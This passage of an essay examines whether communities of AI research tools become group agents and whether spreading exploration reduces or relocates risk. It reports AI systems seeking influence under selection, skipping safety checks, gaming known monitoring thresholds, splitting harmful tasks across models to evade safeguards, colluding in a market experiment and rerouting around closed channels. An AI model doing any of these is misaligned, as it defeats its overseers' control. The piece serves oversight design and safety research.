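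Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this theorem as the first of a long list of similar results. Groups still manage to decide things, because they give up one of the requirements:

| What the group gives up | How it then decides | What happens to the three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | It relies on its members' views being similar enough for majorities to agree with one another | Further discussion may or may not bring them close enough |
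| Anonymity | One member decides | The outcome depends on who that is |
| Systematicity | Members vote on p and q, and the rest follows by logic | The community builds on the result, against the wishes of two reviewers |
| Taking a side on everything | It accepts only what a large majority supports | With three connected propositions, it needs more than two-thirds, so all three reviewers must agree |

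List and Pettit consider the last option impractical for most groups because it would often leave them unable to decide anything. Letting one member decide wastes what the others know. That leaves voting on the premises, so they conclude that a rational group's attitudes cannot simply mirror its members'. Two groups with identical members can also reach opposite decisions if one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion.

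Groups that last for years cannot avoid the problem by considering one question at a time. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the majority votes no, the party has to overrule its members or take back an earlier promise.

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice and a capacity for commitment. In other words, the group can pursue its purposes in more than one way, its members go along with this, and they maintain a common voice that can commit the group. This suggests testing whether a group, when shown that two of its stated positions conflict, revises one and then acts on the revision, rather than merely storing both as an archive would.

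### Whether only individuals act

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) objects that members may not vote sincerely. Suppose the three reviewers vote on the premises. Reviewer 2 thinks the result is correct but unimportant, and does not want the community to build on it. By voting no on p as well as q, Reviewer 2 reduces the support for p to one vote and gets the desired outcome. The group officially holds that the result is incorrect, although two of its three members believe it is correct. One reviewer's strategy explains this position, which would make no sense as the judgement of a rational group. Moen adds that no voting procedure can guarantee sincerity.

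This objection is serious for committees of people, who usually care about the outcome, but weaker for bounded tools. A tool that reports one judgement and stops has no reason to misreport it, unless its training rewarded it for getting certain proposals accepted. The theory of group agency may therefore fit a community of bounded tools better than a community of explorers, each of which has its own project to protect.

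Other critics deny that groups could be agents at all. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a dispute that began in 1979, when Peter French argued that a corporation's hierarchy and decision rules turn individuals' acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in members, because only people have conscious minds that can hold intentions. On this view, a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense.

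Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that people merely synchronise their behaviour. When their votes conflict, we can say they have failed to form a group, instead of crediting the group with a mind that resolves the conflict. Spiegel compares talk of group agents to thermodynamics, which describes a gas more briefly than a particle-by-particle account but describes nothing beyond the particles. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, also argues that individual-level analysis undermines the case for real group agents.

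An engineer can use temperature and pressure to predict that a boiler will burst without deciding whether they exist over and above the particles. Similarly, if treating a community as an agent predicts what it will do after a change, a designer can use the prediction without settling the metaphysics. The critics are right, though, on a practical point: a designer can intervene only through the members, their instructions and the rules that connect them, so a group-level description has to connect to those parts.

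### Firms, markets, laboratories and science

A corporation is the clearest case of a group agent. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual's legal responsibility matched the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have filled this gap. Spiegel replies that penalties on a company can fall on employees and investors who knew nothing of the wrongdoing. That is a good objection to some penalties, but it does not show that the company's procedures did not contribute to the sinking.

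The market in Hayek's tin example adjusts to a shortage, but it has no preferred amount of tin, and nobody can commit it to a course of action. Its prices may count as representations, but the market has no goal for them to serve.

If a director makes every decision, the laboratory's goals are the director's. A laboratory comes much closer to being a group agent when its members decide together what they consider established, keep to it in later papers and assign equipment accordingly. K. Brad Wray argued in 2007 that research teams can know things as groups, because their members depend on one another and have organised themselves around a goal. He denied that a whole research field, or science in general, can do so.

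The philosopher Margaret Gilbert disagrees. On her definition, quoted in Gaboardi (2025), a group believes p if its members "are jointly committed to believe as a body that p", even if most of them don't believe it personally. According to *Science as collective knowledge* (2013), a scientist who is party to the commitment must not flatly deny p, and colleagues have the standing to object if the scientist does. The scientist could still say "personally, I doubt it".

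Such commitments could slow science down. Wray (2024), in *Paradigm Shifts and Group Belief Change*, discusses Gilbert and James Weatherall's claim that a community's core beliefs are hard to change because its members would have to form a new joint commitment. Andersen (2017) examines how far whole communities, as opposed to research teams, have beliefs of this kind, and so how much these commitments could slow science. *Passive Consensus and Active Commitment in the Sciences* (2012) discusses the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and concludes that Gilbert's account must distinguish several kinds of joint commitment to fit real cases. The refinement seems necessary, since thousands of doctors can read the same trials and change their minds without committing themselves to one another.

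Alexander Bird defended a third view in 2010. He argued that science still knows a published discovery after the scientist who made it has died and everyone has forgotten the paper, because anyone who needs the result can find it in the literature, which serves science much as memory serves a person. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* more cautiously treats a community's understanding as a useful fiction.

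On Bird's view, a searchable archive may be enough for an AI community to know things that none of its current members has read. On Gilbert's view, the members would also have to hold one another to what the archive contains. But even if science has beliefs, that does not make it an agent. A government or a company can adopt a goal, such as a vaccine programme, and act on it as one body, but science has no procedure for doing so.

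| Collective | How it represents the world | Its own goals | Group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Accounts and reports | Objectives set by its board | Yes, on List's account |
| Market | Prices | None | No |
| Laboratory | Records and papers | A joint project, in some cases | Depends on how it decides |
| Science as a whole | The literature | None that it can adopt as a body | Probably not |

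Science may benefit from not being an agent. An agent with two conflicting claims has to settle on one before it can act on the matter, but the scientific literature can contain both for decades while different groups pursue each. This helps maintain the transient diversity that a community needs on hard problems. A designer who wants open-endedness therefore has a reason to avoid making the whole community commit to a single view.

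### Agency as successful prediction

The conditions above require someone to identify a group's beliefs and goals, which is difficult when thousands of AI systems exchange messages. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's idea based only on behaviour. It defines a group as an agent when we can predict what the group does by treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed.

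They compare two causal models. The detailed one contains every member, with its choices and what it is trying to achieve. The simple one replaces the group with a single decision-maker. The test then has three steps:

1. Change something in the detailed model, such as the payoff for a certain result.
2. Translate the change into the simple model.
3. Check whether both models predict the same outcome.

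The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if their predictions match for every change that the translation covers. The group counts as an agent if the part of the simple model that represents it always makes the best available choice for some goal.

This definition needs a further condition, because anything fits a goal that ranks all outcomes equally. A stone, for example, perfectly maximises a quantity that never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if the way it chooses changes when its circumstances do.

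Their main example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by trial and error. The actor chooses an action, which changes the state of the world and may bring a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate, so neither is trying to maximise the reward itself.

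Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action A leads to state 2 with a probability of 20 per cent, and action B with a probability of 70 per cent. Otherwise they lead to state 1. At first, state 1 brings a reward 10 per cent of the time and state 2 90 per cent. Then the experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities.

| | Critic's accurate prediction for A | For B | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
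| State 2 usually brings the reward | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | B |
| State 1 usually brings the reward | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 | A |

If the critic's predictions stay fixed during the swap, the actor keeps choosing B, so it does not respond to the reward on its own. Once the critic updates, the actor switches to A. The pair behaves like one agent that pursues the reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid abstraction. This resolves a puzzle from earlier work. A standard analysis of each part alone suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the whole system does.

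A research community could contain the same structure. Suppose one tool writes proposals to get high scores from a second tool, which the community regularly retrains to predict which projects other members will cite. Neither tool aims at citations, but together they will behave as if they did. If members began to cite papers with exaggerated titles, the proposals would soon have exaggerated titles too.

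### Shared goals and voting rules

Members with identical goals can still fail to form an agent. Suppose two laboratories each choose between an old and a new data format, and both want to maximize their joint score, which is 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they differ. If both now use the old format, neither can improve the score by switching alone, so they may both keep it. If they do, modeling them as a single agent gives the wrong prediction, because a single decision-maker would always choose the new format for both.

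The result changes if each laboratory assumes that the other will adapt. Both then choose the new format, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Separate members can thus become one agent by anticipating each other better, without any change in what they want. This may be particularly easy for copies of the same AI model, because each can predict well what the others will do.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured degrees of collective agency in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world's total. Each country sets its pollution level by one of three voting rules. The researchers changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels with a model in which the only players were the five countries. They compared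 the model's predictions with a baseline forecast that the changes would have no effect.

| Voting rule | Model's error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty the best policy, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
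| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was certain to be good, because when citizens' preferences all have the simple form used here, their sum has the same form. The country is then exactly an agent, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median vote is more informative, because it made countries behave very nearly like single agents even though nothing guaranteed that it would.

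Under the random rule, each decision is rational because it comes from one person with consistent preferences. But a different person may decide next time, so the country has no stable goal for the model to learn. In List and Pettit's terms, giving one member all the power solves the inconsistency problem, but it makes the group predictable only if the same member stays in charge. These results come from a small simulation with convenient preferences, and real communities will be harder to model.

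The framework can also rule out collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member's way of choosing ever changes in response to the rest of the system, and the simple model keeps all the information on which the group acts. A community of bounded tools with fixed instructions might meet these conditions, but one that retrains its tools, or gives more work to those that succeed, would not. The theorem offers only limited reassurance, because a missile with a fixed guidance program is not a non-trivial agent by this definition but still follows its target.

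### Checking an AI research community

A community's ability doesn't show whether it is an agent. A network of narrow systems could match a general intelligence, as in the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, without having a goal of its own, and a rather incompetent committee can be a group agent. The builder therefore has to test for goals directly.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to groups of language models, for example to check whether two AI debaters are opposing each other or working together, but they have not yet done so. Existing research communities provide only limited evidence. In Research City, the human mayor sets the broad aims through calls, and in Station, people set the main question. The 1,200 agents that divided up the work of breaking into Hugging Face look more like a group agent, but they may have resembled List's strikers, with each agent pursuing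 the same assignment. To tell the difference, someone would have had to block the agents' route and see whether they reorganised as a whole.

A builder can run such tests in a copy of the community that has no access to outside systems:

| Check | Test | Sign of a group agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it keep its beliefs consistent? | Have it accept p in one month and q in another, then give it evidence against "p and q" | It revises an earlier position, and members act on the revision |
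| Do its decisions differ from its members' judgements? | Ask members separately what they would decide | It regularly carries out decisions that most members reject |
| Does it have a goal that outlasts its members? | Replace a third of the members, including any coordinator | The new members' work soon serves the same end |
| Can it reach the goal in more than one way? | Remove a data source or method on which it relies | Several members change their work so that together they reach the same result |
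| Does one goal predict its behaviour? | Change payoffs, and compare forecasts from a single-agent model with a baseline | The single-agent model is much more accurate on changes it has not seen |

The builder should write down the suspected goal before the last test, because some goal will always fit past behaviour. It also helps to compare the single-agent model with a model of the separate members. If the model of separate members predicts just as well from a few simple rules, there is little reason to call the community an agent.

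None of these signs is alarming in itself, since a well-run community working on its assigned question could show all five. The builder needs to find out where the community's goal comes from, and can do so by changing the assignment and leaving everything else as it was. If the work follows the new assignment, people still set the goal. The community has become an agent if its members keep producing results that serve the old goal, or one that nobody assigned, and if correcting them one at a time makes no lasting difference. The builder should then look for the goal in the connections between members, starting with the rules for scoring, funding and retraining them.

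## Whether spreading exploration across a community removes the risk or moves it

People worry that an AI explorer may have goals that conflict with theirs and be capable enough to pursue those goals anyway. No member of a community of bounded tools has both such goals and that capability.

The community could still become dangerous in other ways. Selection may favour members that gain resources or avoid correction, even if nobody wanted those traits. The members may together form a group agent with a goal that nobody assigned. People may lose control of the selection even while every member works as intended. Spreading exploration across a community lowers the risk only if these dangers add up to less than the danger from the single explorer that the community replaces.

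### Traits that selection favours

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists in a large system, it tends to spread unless something competes with it or suppresses it.

AI training could produce these patterns by accident. Developers try a huge number of behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because good performance makes people rely on it. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. Many more goals would lead a system to seek influence than would match what developers intend. But training changes successful systems gradually, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from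 seeking influence.

Rewarding members that seem trustworthy may not help, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems, and argues that such attempts work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to do the suppressing, and they will face the same pressure.

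Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection can produce similar behaviour in systems that are not trying to gain anything. AI development easily supplies variation, selection and retention because developers adapt systems to different jobs, copy what succeeds and build new versions from old ones.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't intend this, but flukes that did it left more offspring. Similarly, an AI agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The less restricted agent will tend to earn more, so more companies will copy it.

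The argument depends on who selects. Dog breeders made dogs friendlier by choosing which ones had puppies, and people could select AI systems for honesty in the same way. Hendrycks expects competition to defeat such efforts, although he accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this. The argument is therefore stronger for rival companies than for a community with one owner, who is freer to drop a productive member.

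Tomašev and colleagues give a concrete reason for concern. Safety checks take time and computing power, so agents that run them may lose out to agents that don't. Suppose 1 per cent of a community's tools skip a safety check. They finish sooner, so in each round the community copies them 5 per cent more often than the rest. The odds that a randomly chosen tool has the trait start at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by 1.05. After n rounds the odds are 1.05ⁿ/99, and they reach 1 to 1 when

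n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

| Round | Share of tools that skip the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 188 | 99% |

In this example, tools that skip the check make up half the community after nearly two years at one round a week, or after four days at one round an hour. This happens even though nobody wants such tools and the tools have no goal of spreading.

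The selectors would probably not notice that they were favouring these tools. If they approve 21 per cent of proposals from tools with the trait and 20 per cent from the others, the builder would need about 13,000 proposals of each kind before the gap was twice its standard error. The trait's growing share is much easier to see if someone counts it.

The calculation ignores luck, which matters in small communities. Suppose the community always has 1,000 tools, and ten of them start with the trait. A standard formula from population genetics gives the trait about a 63 per cent chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a trait that makes no difference. A neutral shadow would therefore help show whether selection was responsible.

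Inspection can stop a trait from spreading, but only if inspectors catch it often enough. If they remove 10 per cent of the tools that skip the check each round, the multiplier falls to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the trait dies out. But suppose another 1 per cent of tools skip the check in a way that is harder to detect, and inspectors remove only 2 per cent of these each round. Their multiplier is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, so they can still grow to half the community in about 161 rounds.

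A community of bounded tools has some protection that a population of lasting agents lacks, because its designer can keep a tool's result and discard the tool. If every task starts with a fresh copy of an approved model, members inherit nothing directly from one another. Traits could still pass through the archive, since new tools read old results, reuse old code and may be trained on both. Subliminal learning, which the Station agents studied, is one way this could happen. Discarding the tools slows this kind of selection but may not end it.

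### Abilities that no member has

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. In one of their examples, an agent coordinating a financial analysis sends one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run code that identifies trends. The coordinator then combines their work into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

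A company that builds a single general system can test it before release, but a patchwork of agents may have no release date. Its abilities could grow slowly as agents learn to use one another's skills, or jump when someone introduces a program that assigns tasks better. The patchwork might not need a coordinator, since agents could find and hire one another directly.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the network for several warning signs:

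- Groups of agents routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability, at a rate that the monitors should track.
- Some agents settle into a stable, closely connected group, which might act as an "intelligence core".
- The network suddenly gets better at solving problems while it also gathers resources and coordinates more closely.

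A good research community should solve problems that no member could solve alone and keep finding new ways to combine its members' skills, so those signs alone are no reason to shut it down. A sudden build-up of resources is more worrying, especially if the community's assigned work does not require them. But even from all the signs together, the builder would learn only what the network can do, and would still need a test for its goals, such as the one from Jørgensen and colleagues.

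Fixed thresholds may also stop working once the agents know about them. An agent that will be cut off after 1,000 messages an hour can send 999. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do not announce everything they will check.

A network with no goal of its own can still do harm if someone gives it a harmful one. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that an attacker can divide a harmful task between two models. A capable model with strong safeguards does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards does the rest. Testing either model alone would miss this danger. Bounded tools may be especially easy to misuse in this way, because the small part of a project given to a tool may not reveal what the project is for.

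Agents with separate tasks can also form an organisation that nobody planned, as the OpenAI agents that Asaria and colleagues describe did in 2026.

### Too little cooperation, or too much

Members can cause harm together without becoming a group agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that do not fit together.
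- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for anyone.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

In a research community, two tools might miscoordinate if they define a successful experiment differently. Laboratories would be in conflict if each ran so many experiments that the shared computers slowed down for everyone. Reviewers and applicants could collude by approving one another's work.

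Specialisation can make miscoordination worse. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which tell them to move left. The two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. These were versions of GPT-3.5, and better communication should prevent many such failures in newer systems. But Hammond and colleagues note that conflict and collusion may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because they stem from agents' incentives, which more capable agents are better able to act on.

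*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent collusion in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not exchange messages, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits. They could avoid competing if each made only one product and left the other to its rival.

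As a baseline, the researchers calculated what would happen if each firm made its best choice given the other's output. They rated collusion as severe if the firms specialised, or one firm dominated a product, much more than in this baseline.

The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms faced no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions forbade it. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced penalties, starting with a public warning. After that came fines, which rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profits, and a firm that persisted could be suspended. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines.

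| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71.1% |
| Written instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written instructions did not reliably help, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with the instructions than without them. Pairing models from different developers made no clear difference. Variety among models may help a community find new ideas, but the community cannot rely on it to prevent collusion.

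Penalties deter a firm that cares only about profit if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is the expected loss from it. If collusion earns an extra $1,000 and has a 25 per cent chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty has to take away at least $4,000. A research community could apply the same rule to reviewers who approve false results. If it replicates one in five approved results, and replication always exposes a false one, the penalty has to be at least five times what the reviewer gains.

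The experiment is good evidence that enforced penalties can work where instructions do not, but they probably work less well than its results suggest. The program penalised specialisation and market concentration, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. Firms that colluded in another way would have been neither penalised nor detected. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and they tested only two firms at a time. Even under these favourable conditions, collusion remained strong or severe in about a quarter of runs.

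### Selection that people no longer steer

People could gradually lose control of where a community is going even if every member behaves well and obeys the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

People influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot work without them. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and keep their support. If it could get its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines, it would have less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people underestimate this implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

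They say a similar argument could apply to research. Scientists influence research explicitly when they award grants, and implicitly because a line of work usually stops if nobody understands it, wants to teach it or is willing to do it. Bounded tools have no such influence, so they could continue for years with work that people find pointless or repugnant, as long as the selection process kept selecting it. Some members of a community of explorers might refuse such work, so replacing the explorers with obedient tools removes one obstacle to bad research as well as one source of danger.

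Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet even their basic needs. A single research community is much more likely to cause the relative kind, by leaving people with little say in what it investigates. Suppose people make 200 of a community's 1,000 funding decisions each month. If AI reviewers then allow the community to make 10,000 decisions a month, people may still make 200 of them, but their share will fall from 20 to 2 per cent.

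The standard for selection can also drift away from what people want. Christiano warns that AI will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and goals that are not, such as preventing crime. In research, a community might maximise citations while producing little that anyone understands. People could correct the measure for a while, but if the community became too complicated for them to follow, they would need AI to design the corrections and some other simple measure to judge them. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

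People might notice and resist long before this point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause or a political backlash could give people time to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

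This argument rests on plausible steps rather than a measured trend. It is weakest for a single community whose owner can stop the work, change the standard and start again, and stronger where many communities compete, because an owner who pauses to regain control may fall behind the others.

### Why a distributed community may still be safer

These dangers don't mean that one powerful explorer would be safer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate the interactions between agents instead of trying to understand one system's internal reasoning. The case for a distributed community is that its members are narrower, it has more places to inspect, and it has no single goal.

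A narrow member needs access only to what its task requires. A tool that analyses medical records can work without an internet connection, and it can send code to another tool through a gateway that people monitor. If the tool is faulty or dishonest, these limits reduce the harm it can do. An explorer that runs a whole project needs more access, often for longer.

A community also has to pass information between its members, so people can record and check it on the way. Automatic circuit breakers can slow or stop the work if, for example, the number of messages suddenly increases. Christiano's essay lends some support to this idea. He suggests that training a system in parts, instead of only on its final results, may help prevent influence-seeking because people can better understand how the system reasons. But he also warns that once influence-seeking patterns exist, a messy, distributed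 world gives them more ways to spread.

More checks help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a harmful proposal must pass three reviewers that each miss 20 per cent of such proposals. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent get through. If all three are copies of one model and always miss the same proposals, 20 per cent get through.

Using different models would make the mistakes less alike, but it would also give the inspectors more to understand. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each. Ten inspectors who each work 40 hours a week can spend 400 hours a week on one system, but only 24 minutes on each of 1,000 different ones. Running many copies of just five models may be a reasonable compromise,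 since it would leave 80 hours a week for each model. The inspectors would still need time to examine how the copies interact.

The lack of a single goal is the least secure of the three advantages. A community needs some standard for deciding which results to keep, and members that do well by that standard will get more work. If the community also retrains its tools on past decisions, the standard can start to act as a goal for the whole community. Several selectors with different standards and separate budgets would reduce this danger, but would make common safety rules harder to enforce. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their safeguards need some central authority to enforce them, and that whoever gained control of it, whether people or AI agents, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

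Narrow access is the strongest advantage because it limits what members can do, regardless of which traits selection favours. But it has to apply to groups as well as individuals. If one tool can read private data and another can send messages outside the community, the two together can leak the data unless something blocks the path between them.

### Telling removal from relocation

The builder can look for the risk in each place it might have moved to, using an isolated copy of the community:

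| Where the risk may be | Test | Sign that it has moved there | Sign that it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits that selection favours | Count traits that nobody asked for, such as requests for unnecessary processor time, without showing the counts to the selectors | The traits become much more common than in a neutral shadow | They stay about as common as in the shadow |
| An unintended group agent | Change the assignment and close a channel that several members use | Members find another channel and continue to serve the old aim | The work follows the new assignment |
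| Selection that people no longer steer | Have people cancel some projects and change the standard for success | The projects return under other names, or people cannot carry out the change | The work changes within a few rounds and stays changed |

A bad result in any row would show that a danger exists, but not that an explorer would have been safer. To show that, the builder needs to run an explorer on the same research with the same computing budget and the same opportunities to misbehave. For example, the builder might leave the answers to a test where either system could find them. If the explorer used them in 20 of 200 trials and the community in 4 of 200, that would be good evidence that the community was safer in this respect. The community would also need to do the research about as well, because one that achieves very little may be safe only because it is weak.

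The comparison also has to last long enough, because selection takes time to change a community, whereas the explorer may misbehave in its first week if it misbehaves at all. In the example of the skipped safety check, the trait would have grown only from 1 to 1.6 per cent in a ten-round test, and the community would probably have passed. The builder should therefore compare trends as well as totals. If the community's rate of misbehaviour starts lower than the explorer's but keeps rising from round to round while the explorer's stays level, the community has only delayed the risk.
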